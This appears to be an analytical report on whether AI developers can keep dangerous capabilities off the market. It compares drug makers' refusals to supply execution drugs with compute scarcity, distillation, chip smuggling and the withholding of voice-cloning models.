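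Some states changed the drugs again. Oklahoma, Arizona and Ohio used the sedative midazolam in three prolonged executions, including that of Joseph Wood, who took nearly two hours to die in Arizona in July 2014. Midazolam was a complete substitute for thiopental in terms of the number of deaths, but it probably made prisoners suffer more. Boynton (2025), in *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, blames the spread of crueller methods partly on abolitionists' success in blocking drugs.

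Fan reaches a similar conclusion and defends keeping suppliers' names confidential. She argues that attacking the remaining licensed pharmacies pushes states towards dubious foreign sources and firing squads. Her argument is strongest where the state would have carried out the execution anyway. It is weaker for Louisiana, which carried out no executions for 15 years because it couldn't get the drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. The years of life a prisoner gains from a shortage have to be weighed against the suffering of those whom other states executed with worse drugs.

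Louisiana ended its pause in 2025 by executing Jessie Hoffman with nitrogen gas. South Carolina, which had also gone more than a decade without an execution because it lacked drugs, executed Brad Sigmon by firing squad the same year. Idaho made the firing squad its main method in July 2026 and spent almost $1 million on a new chamber, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Drug makers can't prevent executions by either method by refusing to supply drugs. In June 2026 a federal judge found Alabama's nitrogen procedure unconstitutional, and the state said it would instead use lethal injection to execute the prisoner who had sued. Alabama can apparently still get the drugs, so a shortage doesn't explain every move to another method.

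### Executions from 2009 to 2026

The annual figures below come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026), except the one for 2026. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) gives a total of 153 executions from the start of 2022 to 19 November 2026. Subtracting the 114 from 2022 through 2025 leaves 39 for 2026.

| Year | Executions | Drug supply and methods |
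|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | |
| 2010 | 46 | Thiopental runs short; Oklahoma switches to pentobarbital |
| 2011 | 43 | Hospira leaves the market; Lundbeck restricts pentobarbital |
| 2012 | 43 | Federal judge blocks thiopental imports |
| 2013 | 39 | |
| 2014 | 35 | Prolonged executions with midazolam |
| 2015 | 28 | FDA stops shipments from India |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer bans use of its drugs |
| 2017 | 23 | |
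| 2018 | 25 | |
| 2019 | 22 | |
| 2020 | 17 | |
| 2021 | 11 | |
| 2022 | 18 | |
| 2023 | 24 | |
| 2024 | 25 | |
| 2025 | 47 | Louisiana uses nitrogen; South Carolina uses a firing squad |
| 2026 | 39 (to 19 November) | Idaho adopts the firing squad |

Injection remains by far the most common method, accounting for 1,475 of the 1,666 executions between 1977 and mid-May 2026. Another 163 were by electrocution, 19 by gas, 6 by firing squad and 3 by hanging.

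Scholars who have studied the decline think drug supply played a large role. Fordham Law News' *Denno on Lethal Injection Secrecy* (2013) reports that the legal scholar Deborah Denno judged the shortages a bigger obstacle to lethal injection than the court challenges of the time. Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, calls problems with lethal injection "a big part of the story" and cites a count of twelve states where those problems had put executions on hold. But the problems include botched executions and the lawsuits that followed, as well as drug shortages. Berger also suspects that some officials who say they can't get drugs aren't trying very hard, because support for the death penalty in their states is lukewarm and they would rather avoid the subject.

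Other causes had been reducing executions long before the shortage, from 98 in 1999 to 37 in 2008, when thiopental was still available. The drop to 2016 is 62% if measured from 2009, but 46% if measured from 2008. Juries and judges also impose far fewer death sentences, with 23 in 2025 compared with 325 in the peak year of 1986. The two years with the fewest executions, 2020 and 2021, were the first two of the pandemic.

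The effect differed greatly between Texas and Louisiana. Texas still uses pentobarbital, yet it executed only 73 people between 2016 and mid-August 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*). That is about seven a year, compared with an average of twelve since 1977. Because Texas has the drug, the slowdown must have other causes. Louisiana executed 28 people in the 33 years before its pause. At that rate, 15 years without drugs would have prevented or delayed about 13 executions. The true number is probably lower, because executions were becoming rarer nationally anyway. In the substitution formula, r was close to 1 in Texas and, until 2025, close to 0 in Louisiana.

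Drug supply therefore probably explains a substantial part of the fall in executions between 2011 and 2016, mostly in certain states. To estimate the percentage, a researcher would have to compare states that lost their supply with similar states that kept it.

The later rise in executions has little to do with drugs. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) attributes the jump from 25 to 47 almost entirely to Florida, which executed 19 people that year. Florida had a supply of drugs despite the makers' controls, and used a three-drug injection each time. Its governor, who alone decides when to schedule executions, wanted to use that supply. In the rest of the country, executions fell from 18 in the first half of 2025 to 7 in the first half of 2026, according to the Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026).

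### Conditions for a chokepoint

Scholars disagree about who was behind the refusals. Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that European governments were the true instigators and used the drug companies as their agents. Berger thinks this is incomplete and points to doctors, investors, regulators and companies, who mostly acted separately and for their own reasons. Italy certainly forced Hospira's decision. Lundbeck, however, made its pentobarbital in Kansas (Olsen and Bluestein, *Danes restrict US use of death penalty drug*), so it didn't need a European export licence to supply American buyers. Public opinion, campaigners and its own view of its business better explain its decision. European pressure is also a less obvious explanation for Pfizer's refusal, since Pfizer was an American company.

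Drug makers could restrict executions partly because prisons were such a small market. Nembutal made up less than 1% of Lundbeck's sales, and prisons can have bought only a fraction of that, so refusing them cost Lundbeck very little. Other manufacturers had almost no reason to step in, because a few dozen executions a year would never repay the cost of building a production line and getting FDA approval. An AI company, by contrast, can build a capable model for its ordinary customers and end up supplying the harmful use as well.

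Lundbeck's drug stayed on sale for patients, which made its refusal to supply executions much easier to defend and keep up. Lundbeck could block a single use because hospitals and prisons receive drugs at different addresses. A developer that blocks one use of a general-purpose model often has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones sent by the same customer. *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs* (Riley, 2017) describes how the drug makers' controls also made it harder for patients to get medicines for assisted dying.

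The case suggests eight conditions under which a refusal to sell creates a chokepoint. The execution drugs met the first seven well in 2011 but never fully met the eighth. Compounding and secrecy later weakened several of those seven.

1. Very few suppliers can make the product, and the others refuse too. For AI, the count has to include every developer whose model has the ability in question, as well as any open-weight model that has it.
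2. New suppliers take years to appear. Drug approval and the need for a factory slowed them down until states turned to compounding pharmacies. The AI equivalents are the cost of building a similar model and the time it takes.
3. The supplier can follow the product to its final user, who can't copy it. Lundbeck could track vials, and a prison used each one up. Chips for AI are physical goods too, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can duplicate them.
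4. The unwanted buyers are few and easy to recognise. Lundbeck had to look out for the prison systems of at most 35 states and the federal government. An AI developer may have to pick out a handful of attackers among millions of users.
5. Refusing costs the supplier little, and replacing it would earn a newcomer little. The relevant figures for AI are the revenue that a developer gives up and the revenue that a rival could expect from a similar model.
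6. Someone outside the company penalises it for giving in. Italy threatened liability, and investors sold shares. A developer's restraint is more fragile if governments, investors and customers don't mind its ending, or want it to end.
7. The supplier can block the harmful use and keep serving everyone else. For AI this depends on how well safeguards separate the two, and on how much legitimate work they block by mistake.
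8. The refused buyers have no other way to reach the same end. States had the firing squad and nitrogen. For an AI model that finds software flaws, the test is how much an attacker could still do with weaker models, ordinary hacking tools and skilled people.

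## Whether scarce computing power gives AI developers the same control

Hospira and Lundbeck could each cut off a drug because no other company was ready to make it. An AI developer may seem to be in a similar position because training a frontier model takes so much computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the requirement at 10,000 or even 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips). Few companies can pay for, house, and power that many chips. According to this argument, if a developer withholds its model, the people it refuses can't get an equivalent elsewhere because hardly anyone else could have trained one.

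Compute is certainly scarce. But scarcity gives power to those who control the supply, and most AI developers are among the customers.

### From lithography machines to models

The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones. Fabrication companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea use the machines to make chips. Barnett writes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the necessary lithography machines and fast memory. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so many new competitors are unlikely to enter these stages soon.

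Chip designers send their plans to fabrication plants. Nvidia and AMD design chips for many buyers, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei supplies China. Most of the finished chips go to cloud companies, which install them in data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds AI computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI found that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad.

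Several leading AI developers rent computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, these three probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

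Companies that don't withhold models, and the governments that regulate those companies, therefore control the stages of the computing supply chain with the fewest suppliers. ASML could refuse to sell a machine, TSMC could turn down a chip design, and a government could forbid either transaction. Anthropic can't do any of this to a competitor. Google comes closest, since it designs chips, owns data centres and trains models, but it still relies on other companies to manufacture the chips. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of its main competitors in AI models.

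Renting creates a further problem for unilateral restraint, in which one company holds back without an agreement with its competitors. A developer that cancels a training run doesn't take the chips off the market unless it keeps paying for them and leaves them idle. Otherwise the cloud company can rent them to someone else. Demand was high in 2026, with the hourly price of a GPU up about 30% for the year by May. By then, xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. This commercial deal had nothing to do with restraint, but it shows how easily one developer's chips can end up training another's models.

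### Counting the developers

By a strict count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train models near the frontier in late 2026. A looser count adds xAI and Meta, which have the compute even if their models have not always kept up, and at least two Chinese companies, bringing the total to seven or more. In June, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself), according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A month later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun are also building large models in China.

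Several independent developers make a weaker chokepoint than one, even if each is fairly responsible. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of withholding a dangerous ability for a year. The chance that the ability stays off the market for the year is then 90% with one developer, 73% with three, and 48% with seven.

Real decisions aren't independent. A frightening demonstration might persuade all seven companies to hold back, which would raise the joint chance above 48%. But competition lowers it, because once one company sells the ability, the other six give up revenue by withholding it and no longer keep it from anyone. Lundbeck didn't face this problem in 2011 because it was the only licensed supplier of its drug.

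### The drug makers' conditions applied to AI

AI developers don't fully meet any of the eight conditions suggested by the case of execution drugs. Chip suppliers come closer to meeting the conditions on scarcity and penalties, but not all eight.

1. Few suppliers, all refusing. Three to seven developers can train near the frontier, and one company's refusal doesn't oblige the others to follow. Far fewer companies can make advanced chips.
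2. Years before new suppliers appear. A new chip industry would take decades to build, but a company that already has the chips and the staff can train a model in months.
3. A product that the supplier can trace and the user can't copy. A developer that keeps its weights can see which account sent each request. But the customer can save the answers and train another model on them, which no prison could do with a used vial.
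4. Unwanted buyers who are few and easy to recognise. An attacker looks like any other customer until the harmful request arrives. The buyers whom chip suppliers must refuse are larger and fewer, but they can set up shell companies.
5. Little money at stake. Refusing prisons cost Lundbeck very little. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimates of laboratory compute, so a leading model is expensive to withhold and lucrative to replace.
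6. An outside penalty for giving in. Chip sellers break American law if they ship restricted products to China without a licence. A developer that ends a voluntary restraint usually breaks no law, although the June 2026 order on Fable 5 shows that a government can step in after a release.
7. A way to block the harmful use and serve everyone else. Developers partly meet this condition by using classifiers. Chip makers do worse than developers here, since the same chip can run a cancer study or a cyberattack.
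8. No other way to the same end. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the flaws that Mythos finds without using such models. The security company Aisle claimed that its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

The time a follower needs depends on how much compute it needs, and that amount keeps falling.

### The falling cost of the same capability

Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed falls about 10-fold each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2-fold to 6-fold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress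 Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60-fold, based on the model that reached each level with the least compute.

The range makes a big difference. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips today. The table shows how many chips of the same type another company would need to match it in the same training time.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
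|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 times | 2,000 | 40 | about 1 |

A company with 1,000 chips could match the model after two years at the middle rate, but only after more than six and a half years at the slowest.

But small developers may not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. However, applying results from such small experiments to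 modern models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000.

The table also doesn't mean that a small company can catch up with the frontier, since the leaders use the better methods too. Their largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. But the important question for a withheld model is how long a follower takes to reach the level the leader has already passed.

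A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, that both expand at the same rate, and that both get new methods at the same time. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, each company's effective compute (its compute adjusted for better methods) grows by 5g. The follower's lag in years, L, is the time in which its effective compute grows tenfold:

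(5g)^L = 10

The lag is exactly one year if g is 2, about seven months if g is 10, and about five months if g is 50. At these rates, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of a year at most.

By one measure, the real gap is at least that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. The simple model predicts a longer lag at all three rates. The actual lag may be shorter because the spending figures include compute for experiments and serving customers, so the gap in training compute could be less than tenfold. Followers may also benefit from the leaders' work.

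Some of that help consists of ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. However, the leaders also get ideas from their followers' papers.

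The leaders may also be speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Larger training runs and better methods both reduce that error, so the calculation does not measure g. If OpenAI has found better methods and can keep them secret, those methods will lengthen its lead until other companies rediscover them.

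### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation helps followers more directly than ideas do. It needs only a stronger model's answers, so keeping that model's weights private doesn't prevent it.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (Paganini, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, 2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Paganini also notes that distillation is a legitimate and common technique.

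China had rejected a similar accusation in April, when its embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*). American companies have also reported evidence of the practice. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024, and Google later reported attempts on its Gemini models. But these companies compete with the accused ones and have an interest in explaining Chinese success this way.

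People dispute how much distillation helps more than whether it happens. In one experiment, researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 model into much smaller ones. One of these, with about a fifth as many weights in use at any moment, scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, but 49.1% on difficult science questions, against 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has questioned whether distilled models' abilities will last as companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

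Kimi K3's test results suggest that distillation may not transfer all of a model's hacking skill. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. British and American government institutes then tested its hacking skills, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the American models averaged 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

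The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may explain the difference. They block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that collects Claude's answers would get few examples of that kind. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, which revealed abilities that ordinary users can't reach. If The Decoder is right, blocking a use in a model on sale also slows the spread of that ability to competitors. But Moonshot may instead have lacked the compute for the long trial-and-error training that such skills require. Comparing subjects would help separate the two explanations. Fable's classifiers also block some biology and chemistry requests, so if gaps in the copied answers are the cause, Kimi K3 should be unusually weak in those areas too.

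### Smuggled and rented chips

A developer can also get around the shortage by obtaining chips that the law is meant to keep from it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips, and said they reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

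Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after it changed owners and about three weeks after Washington tightened its rules. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, with a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Huang said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections, but that he had seen no proof of smuggling. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

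Lundbeck kept track of its drug by using a single distributor. Nvidia's task is harder, because other companies build its chips into computers and resell them, and one buyer can be worth billions in sales. Nvidia could still do more to track its chips, since they are physical objects. Barnett proposes building tracking devices into new chips, so that a chip would have to confirm its location to work.

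The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain, but Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so smuggling on that scale would add perhaps a tenth to their total and leave them far behind the American cloud companies. But 100,000 chips is also Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model, so a single developer that gathered them in one place could attempt a frontier-scale run.

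A Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, announced a rule meant to close this gap. Data centres now need a licence if they use restricted chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, too recently to know how well it works.

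### Training a model and running it

The amounts of compute discussed so far are mostly for training. A finished frontier model can run on only a few GPUs, as Barnett notes, so the scarcity that keeps most companies from building one doesn't keep them from using one. Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on various benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

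Scarce compute still limits how many copies of a model someone can run. Someone who wants to break into one company may need only one copy of a capable model, but a state that wants to attack thousands of companies at once, or a business with millions of customers, needs data centres. Scarce compute therefore limits how widely people can use an ability long after it has stopped limiting who can use it. This means that withholding an ability is least effective against harms that a single user can cause, and more effective against harms that depend on running a model at large scale.

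### What compute still decides

Companies with more compute usually reach a new ability first. They can train larger models and run more experiments, and experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI laboratories. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that greater efficiency can make up for having a tenth as much. Kimi K3's results fit that view. Its general scores were close to the leaders', but it was well behind on hacking, the ability Anthropic was most concerned to withhold.

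Lower revenue may keep Chinese AI companies behind American ones. Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have far less to spend on chips. Z.AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. It could widen further if the leading companies use their spare compute to run AI systems as researchers, since the companies with the most chips can run the most of them.

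Export controls affect this advantage, and governments can tighten them. McGuire expects Congress to restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and to ban exports of an important type of ASML machine. Governments can also loosen controls. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell its H200 chip to China. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

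Tighter controls could lengthen the leader's lead by months, according to the simple model of the follower's lag. If methods improve tenfold a year, doubling the leader's advantage in compute from 10 times to 20 would lengthen its lead from about seven months to nine. An advantage of 100 times would make it fourteen. That could give people more time to repair software before attackers get a comparable tool, but Anthropic can't impose such controls itself. They also wouldn't slow OpenAI or Google, which could buy or rent the same chips as before.

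## Voice cloning and the cost of building a substitute

A shortage of chips protects a developer's lead only when a competitor would need many of them. A voice-cloning model, which produces new speech in a particular person's voice, can be trained on very few. In 2024 researchers in Shanghai and their partners trained a good one on eight GPUs in just over a week and put it online for anyone to download.

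Reproduction cost is what another party would have to spend to build an equivalent system from scratch. It covers chips, data and staff, including staff time spent on failed attempts. This cost varies enormously between AI abilities. Training a frontier language model, which has to write software, explain tax law and hold a conversation, takes 10,000 GPUs or more. A model that does one narrow job can be far smaller and therefore cheaper to build. The cost falls further if the data is free to download, the method is published, and the builders can test their results without hiring experts. Voice cloning had all these advantages by 2023.

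### How a model copies a voice

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system that imitates a speaker's voice. It uses a codec, a program that compresses sound, to cut each second of speech into 75 frames and describe each frame with eight numbers, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 numbers. The user supplies a short recording, its transcript and a new text to read out. VALL-E treats the recording's numbers as the start of a sequence and predicts how it would continue if the same person read the new text, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. One network predicts the first number of each frame, a second predicts the other seven, and the codec turns the result back into sound.

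VALL-E imitates a person's voice from a recording, without extra training on that person. When Wang and colleagues left the recording out of the first network's input, a voice-similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but a speech recogniser still got 5.9% of the words wrong, the same as before. VALL-E had learned how English sounds from its training data and took the speaker's voice from the recording.

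A voice-cloning model has a much smaller task than a chatbot, because the user supplies the text and the model doesn't have to know any facts or work anything out. The Microsoft team trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks with about 7,000 speakers, using 16 GPUs and a ready-made codec. Testing also took little work, since one program can transcribe the generated speech and count the wrong words while another compares the voices.

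The Shanghai model, F5-TTS, has 336 million weights. Chen, Niu and colleagues trained it on about 95,000 hours of speech from a public collection (*F5-TTS*, 2024). Training on eight GPUs for a week takes 1,344 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,700 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes salaries, earlier experiments and collecting the speech, but even if those cost fifty times as much, a small company could afford the total. *More Data, Fewer Diacritics* (2026) describes eight Arabic voice models that one research group trained using the F5-TTS design, each on a different set of data.

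Building a voice-cloning model that meets the 2023 standard keeps getting cheaper, but matching the best current model may not. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese Qwen team trained its open-weight voice model on more than 5 million hours of speech, over 80 times as much as Microsoft used for VALL-E.

### What Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI held back

Microsoft published VALL-E's design and some audio samples but did not release the model. It claimed that the model could copy a voice from a three-second recording, and its researchers warned that people could use it to fool voice identification or impersonate someone. SiliconANGLE (2023) gave this risk as the reason Microsoft had not released it.

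Microsoft followed VALL-E with VALL-E 2 in June 2024. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the system as the first of its kind to reach human parity, meaning that its speech scored better than real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Microsoft based this claim on only two collections of recordings. The company's demonstrations used voice samples of three, five and ten seconds. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page still called VALL-E 2 purely a research project, with no plans for a product or wider public access.

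Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023 and claimed it could match a voice from two seconds of audio. In Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), the company declined to release the model or its code "at this time" because of the risk of misuse. It did publish a detailed paper and a way to tell Voicebox's output from real speech. Meta appears never to have released the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the first version of Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-cloning model, to late 2022. The model powered ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and six preset voices for developers from November. OpenAI did not tell the public until 29 March 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), that the model could copy anyone's voice from a 15-second sample. It limited that use to a small group of partners,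 citing the risk of misuse, especially in an election year.

OpenAI therefore gave up less by withholding voice cloning than it would have by shelving the model. Customers could pay for speech from Voice Engine, but they couldn't give it a new voice to copy. Few AI capabilities let a developer sell one use and withhold another so easily. OpenAI also said it thought any broad release should include a check that the speaker had knowingly agreed and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

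More than a year later, BGR noted that Voice Engine was still unreleased. In December 2025, OpenAI announced broader access to its Custom Voices service, but *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) said that access remained limited to "eligible customers" for safety reasons. As of late October 2026, an approved customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, plus a sample of up to 60 seconds in the same voice. OpenAI rejects the request if the two voices don't match. It also lets any developer create a new voice from a written description, but tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person.

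### How long the substitutes took

Some voice cloning was publicly available before any of these announcements. Microsoft's researchers compared VALL-E with YourTTS, which was already open-weight. But YourTTS was a poor substitute. On a five-point scale of similarity to the original speaker, listeners gave it 3.45, VALL-E 4.38 and real recordings 4.5. In May 2023, Betker's *Better speech synthesis through scaling* described another open-weight system, TorToise, which can speak in many voices.

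When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, several startups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to the general public, according to Fortune (2024). Robocalls imitating President Joe Biden's voice, presumably made without OpenAI's help, had reached thousands of voters before New Hampshire's January primary, and the state's authorities were investigating them.

The table shows the time from each announcement to two kinds of substitute. The commercial services were on sale no later than March 2024, so the first two figures in that column are upper limits.

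| Withheld system | Announced | Wait for a public commercial service | Wait for F5-TTS (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | At most 14 months | 21 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | At most 9 months | 16 months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | None | About 6 months |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | None | 4 months |

F5-TTS is a cautious choice for the first comparable open-weight model, because an earlier one might qualify. A year after its release, *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) still counted it among the best or nearly the best models, but noted that many other leading models, notably Seed-TTS, were not public. By a stricter standard, the first open-weight match for VALL-E 2 might instead be Qwen3-TTS, which needs a three-second sample and came out in January 2026. The gap would then be 19 months instead of 4.

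Nobody outside the companies can settle which model first matched a withheld one, because a withheld model is hard to test. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) leaves VALL-E out of its listening tests because Meta's researchers couldn't get access to it. Researchers who later wanted to test Voicebox had the same problem, because Meta withheld it too.

Meta kept Voicebox's weights, but its paper gave competitors much of what they needed to make their own model, which probably shortened the wait for a substitute. Meta's researchers trained Voicebox to fill in a hidden part of a recording using the transcript and the surrounding sound. To clone a voice, the model treats the sample as the start of a recording and fills in the rest from the new text. Chen and colleagues trained F5-TTS on the same task, and the system they set out to improve was itself an adaptation of Voicebox.

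However, a published design doesn't guarantee that a copy will be as good as the original. *DiFlow-TTS* (2025) compares several systems, including a version of VALL-E that other researchers rebuilt with an open toolkit and trained on 500 hours of speech, less than 1% of what Microsoft used.

### VibeVoice

Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2 but released another speech model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025. VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page records that the company removed the code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent." The notice gives no examples.

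According to the project description on PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software, Microsoft deleted the larger version of VibeVoice and took down the code on 4 September, ten days after the release. A developer had copied the code about two days earlier and had also saved the models. By 6 September there was unofficial software for training VibeVoice further.

Copies of the larger model were still on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in August 2026. One, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, works with the site's own widely used software. Another includes the original model card, in which Microsoft described an inaudible watermark that lets others identify audio made with VibeVoice. Microsoft hadn't withdrawn every version itself, and its *VibeVoice* collection still offered the weights of a smaller one in July 2026.

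VibeVoice is the closest comparison for VALL-E 2, because the same company released one speech model and withheld the other. Withholding VALL-E 2 has kept the model itself out of public hands for more than two years, whereas withdrawing VibeVoice after ten days did not keep it from the public. But people who wanted to clone a voice could use F5-TTS both while VibeVoice was officially available and after it was withdrawn.

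### Are the open models good enough for fraud?

Standard tests don't directly measure the quality that matters here, which is how well a voice, often cloned from a poor recording, deceives someone over the phone. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared four cloning systems, including Qwen3-TTS and F5-TTS, on audiobook-style reading, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of system. Human listeners also ranked the systems differently from the automatic measures. The model that scores best on audiobooks may not be the best at imitating a frightened relative.

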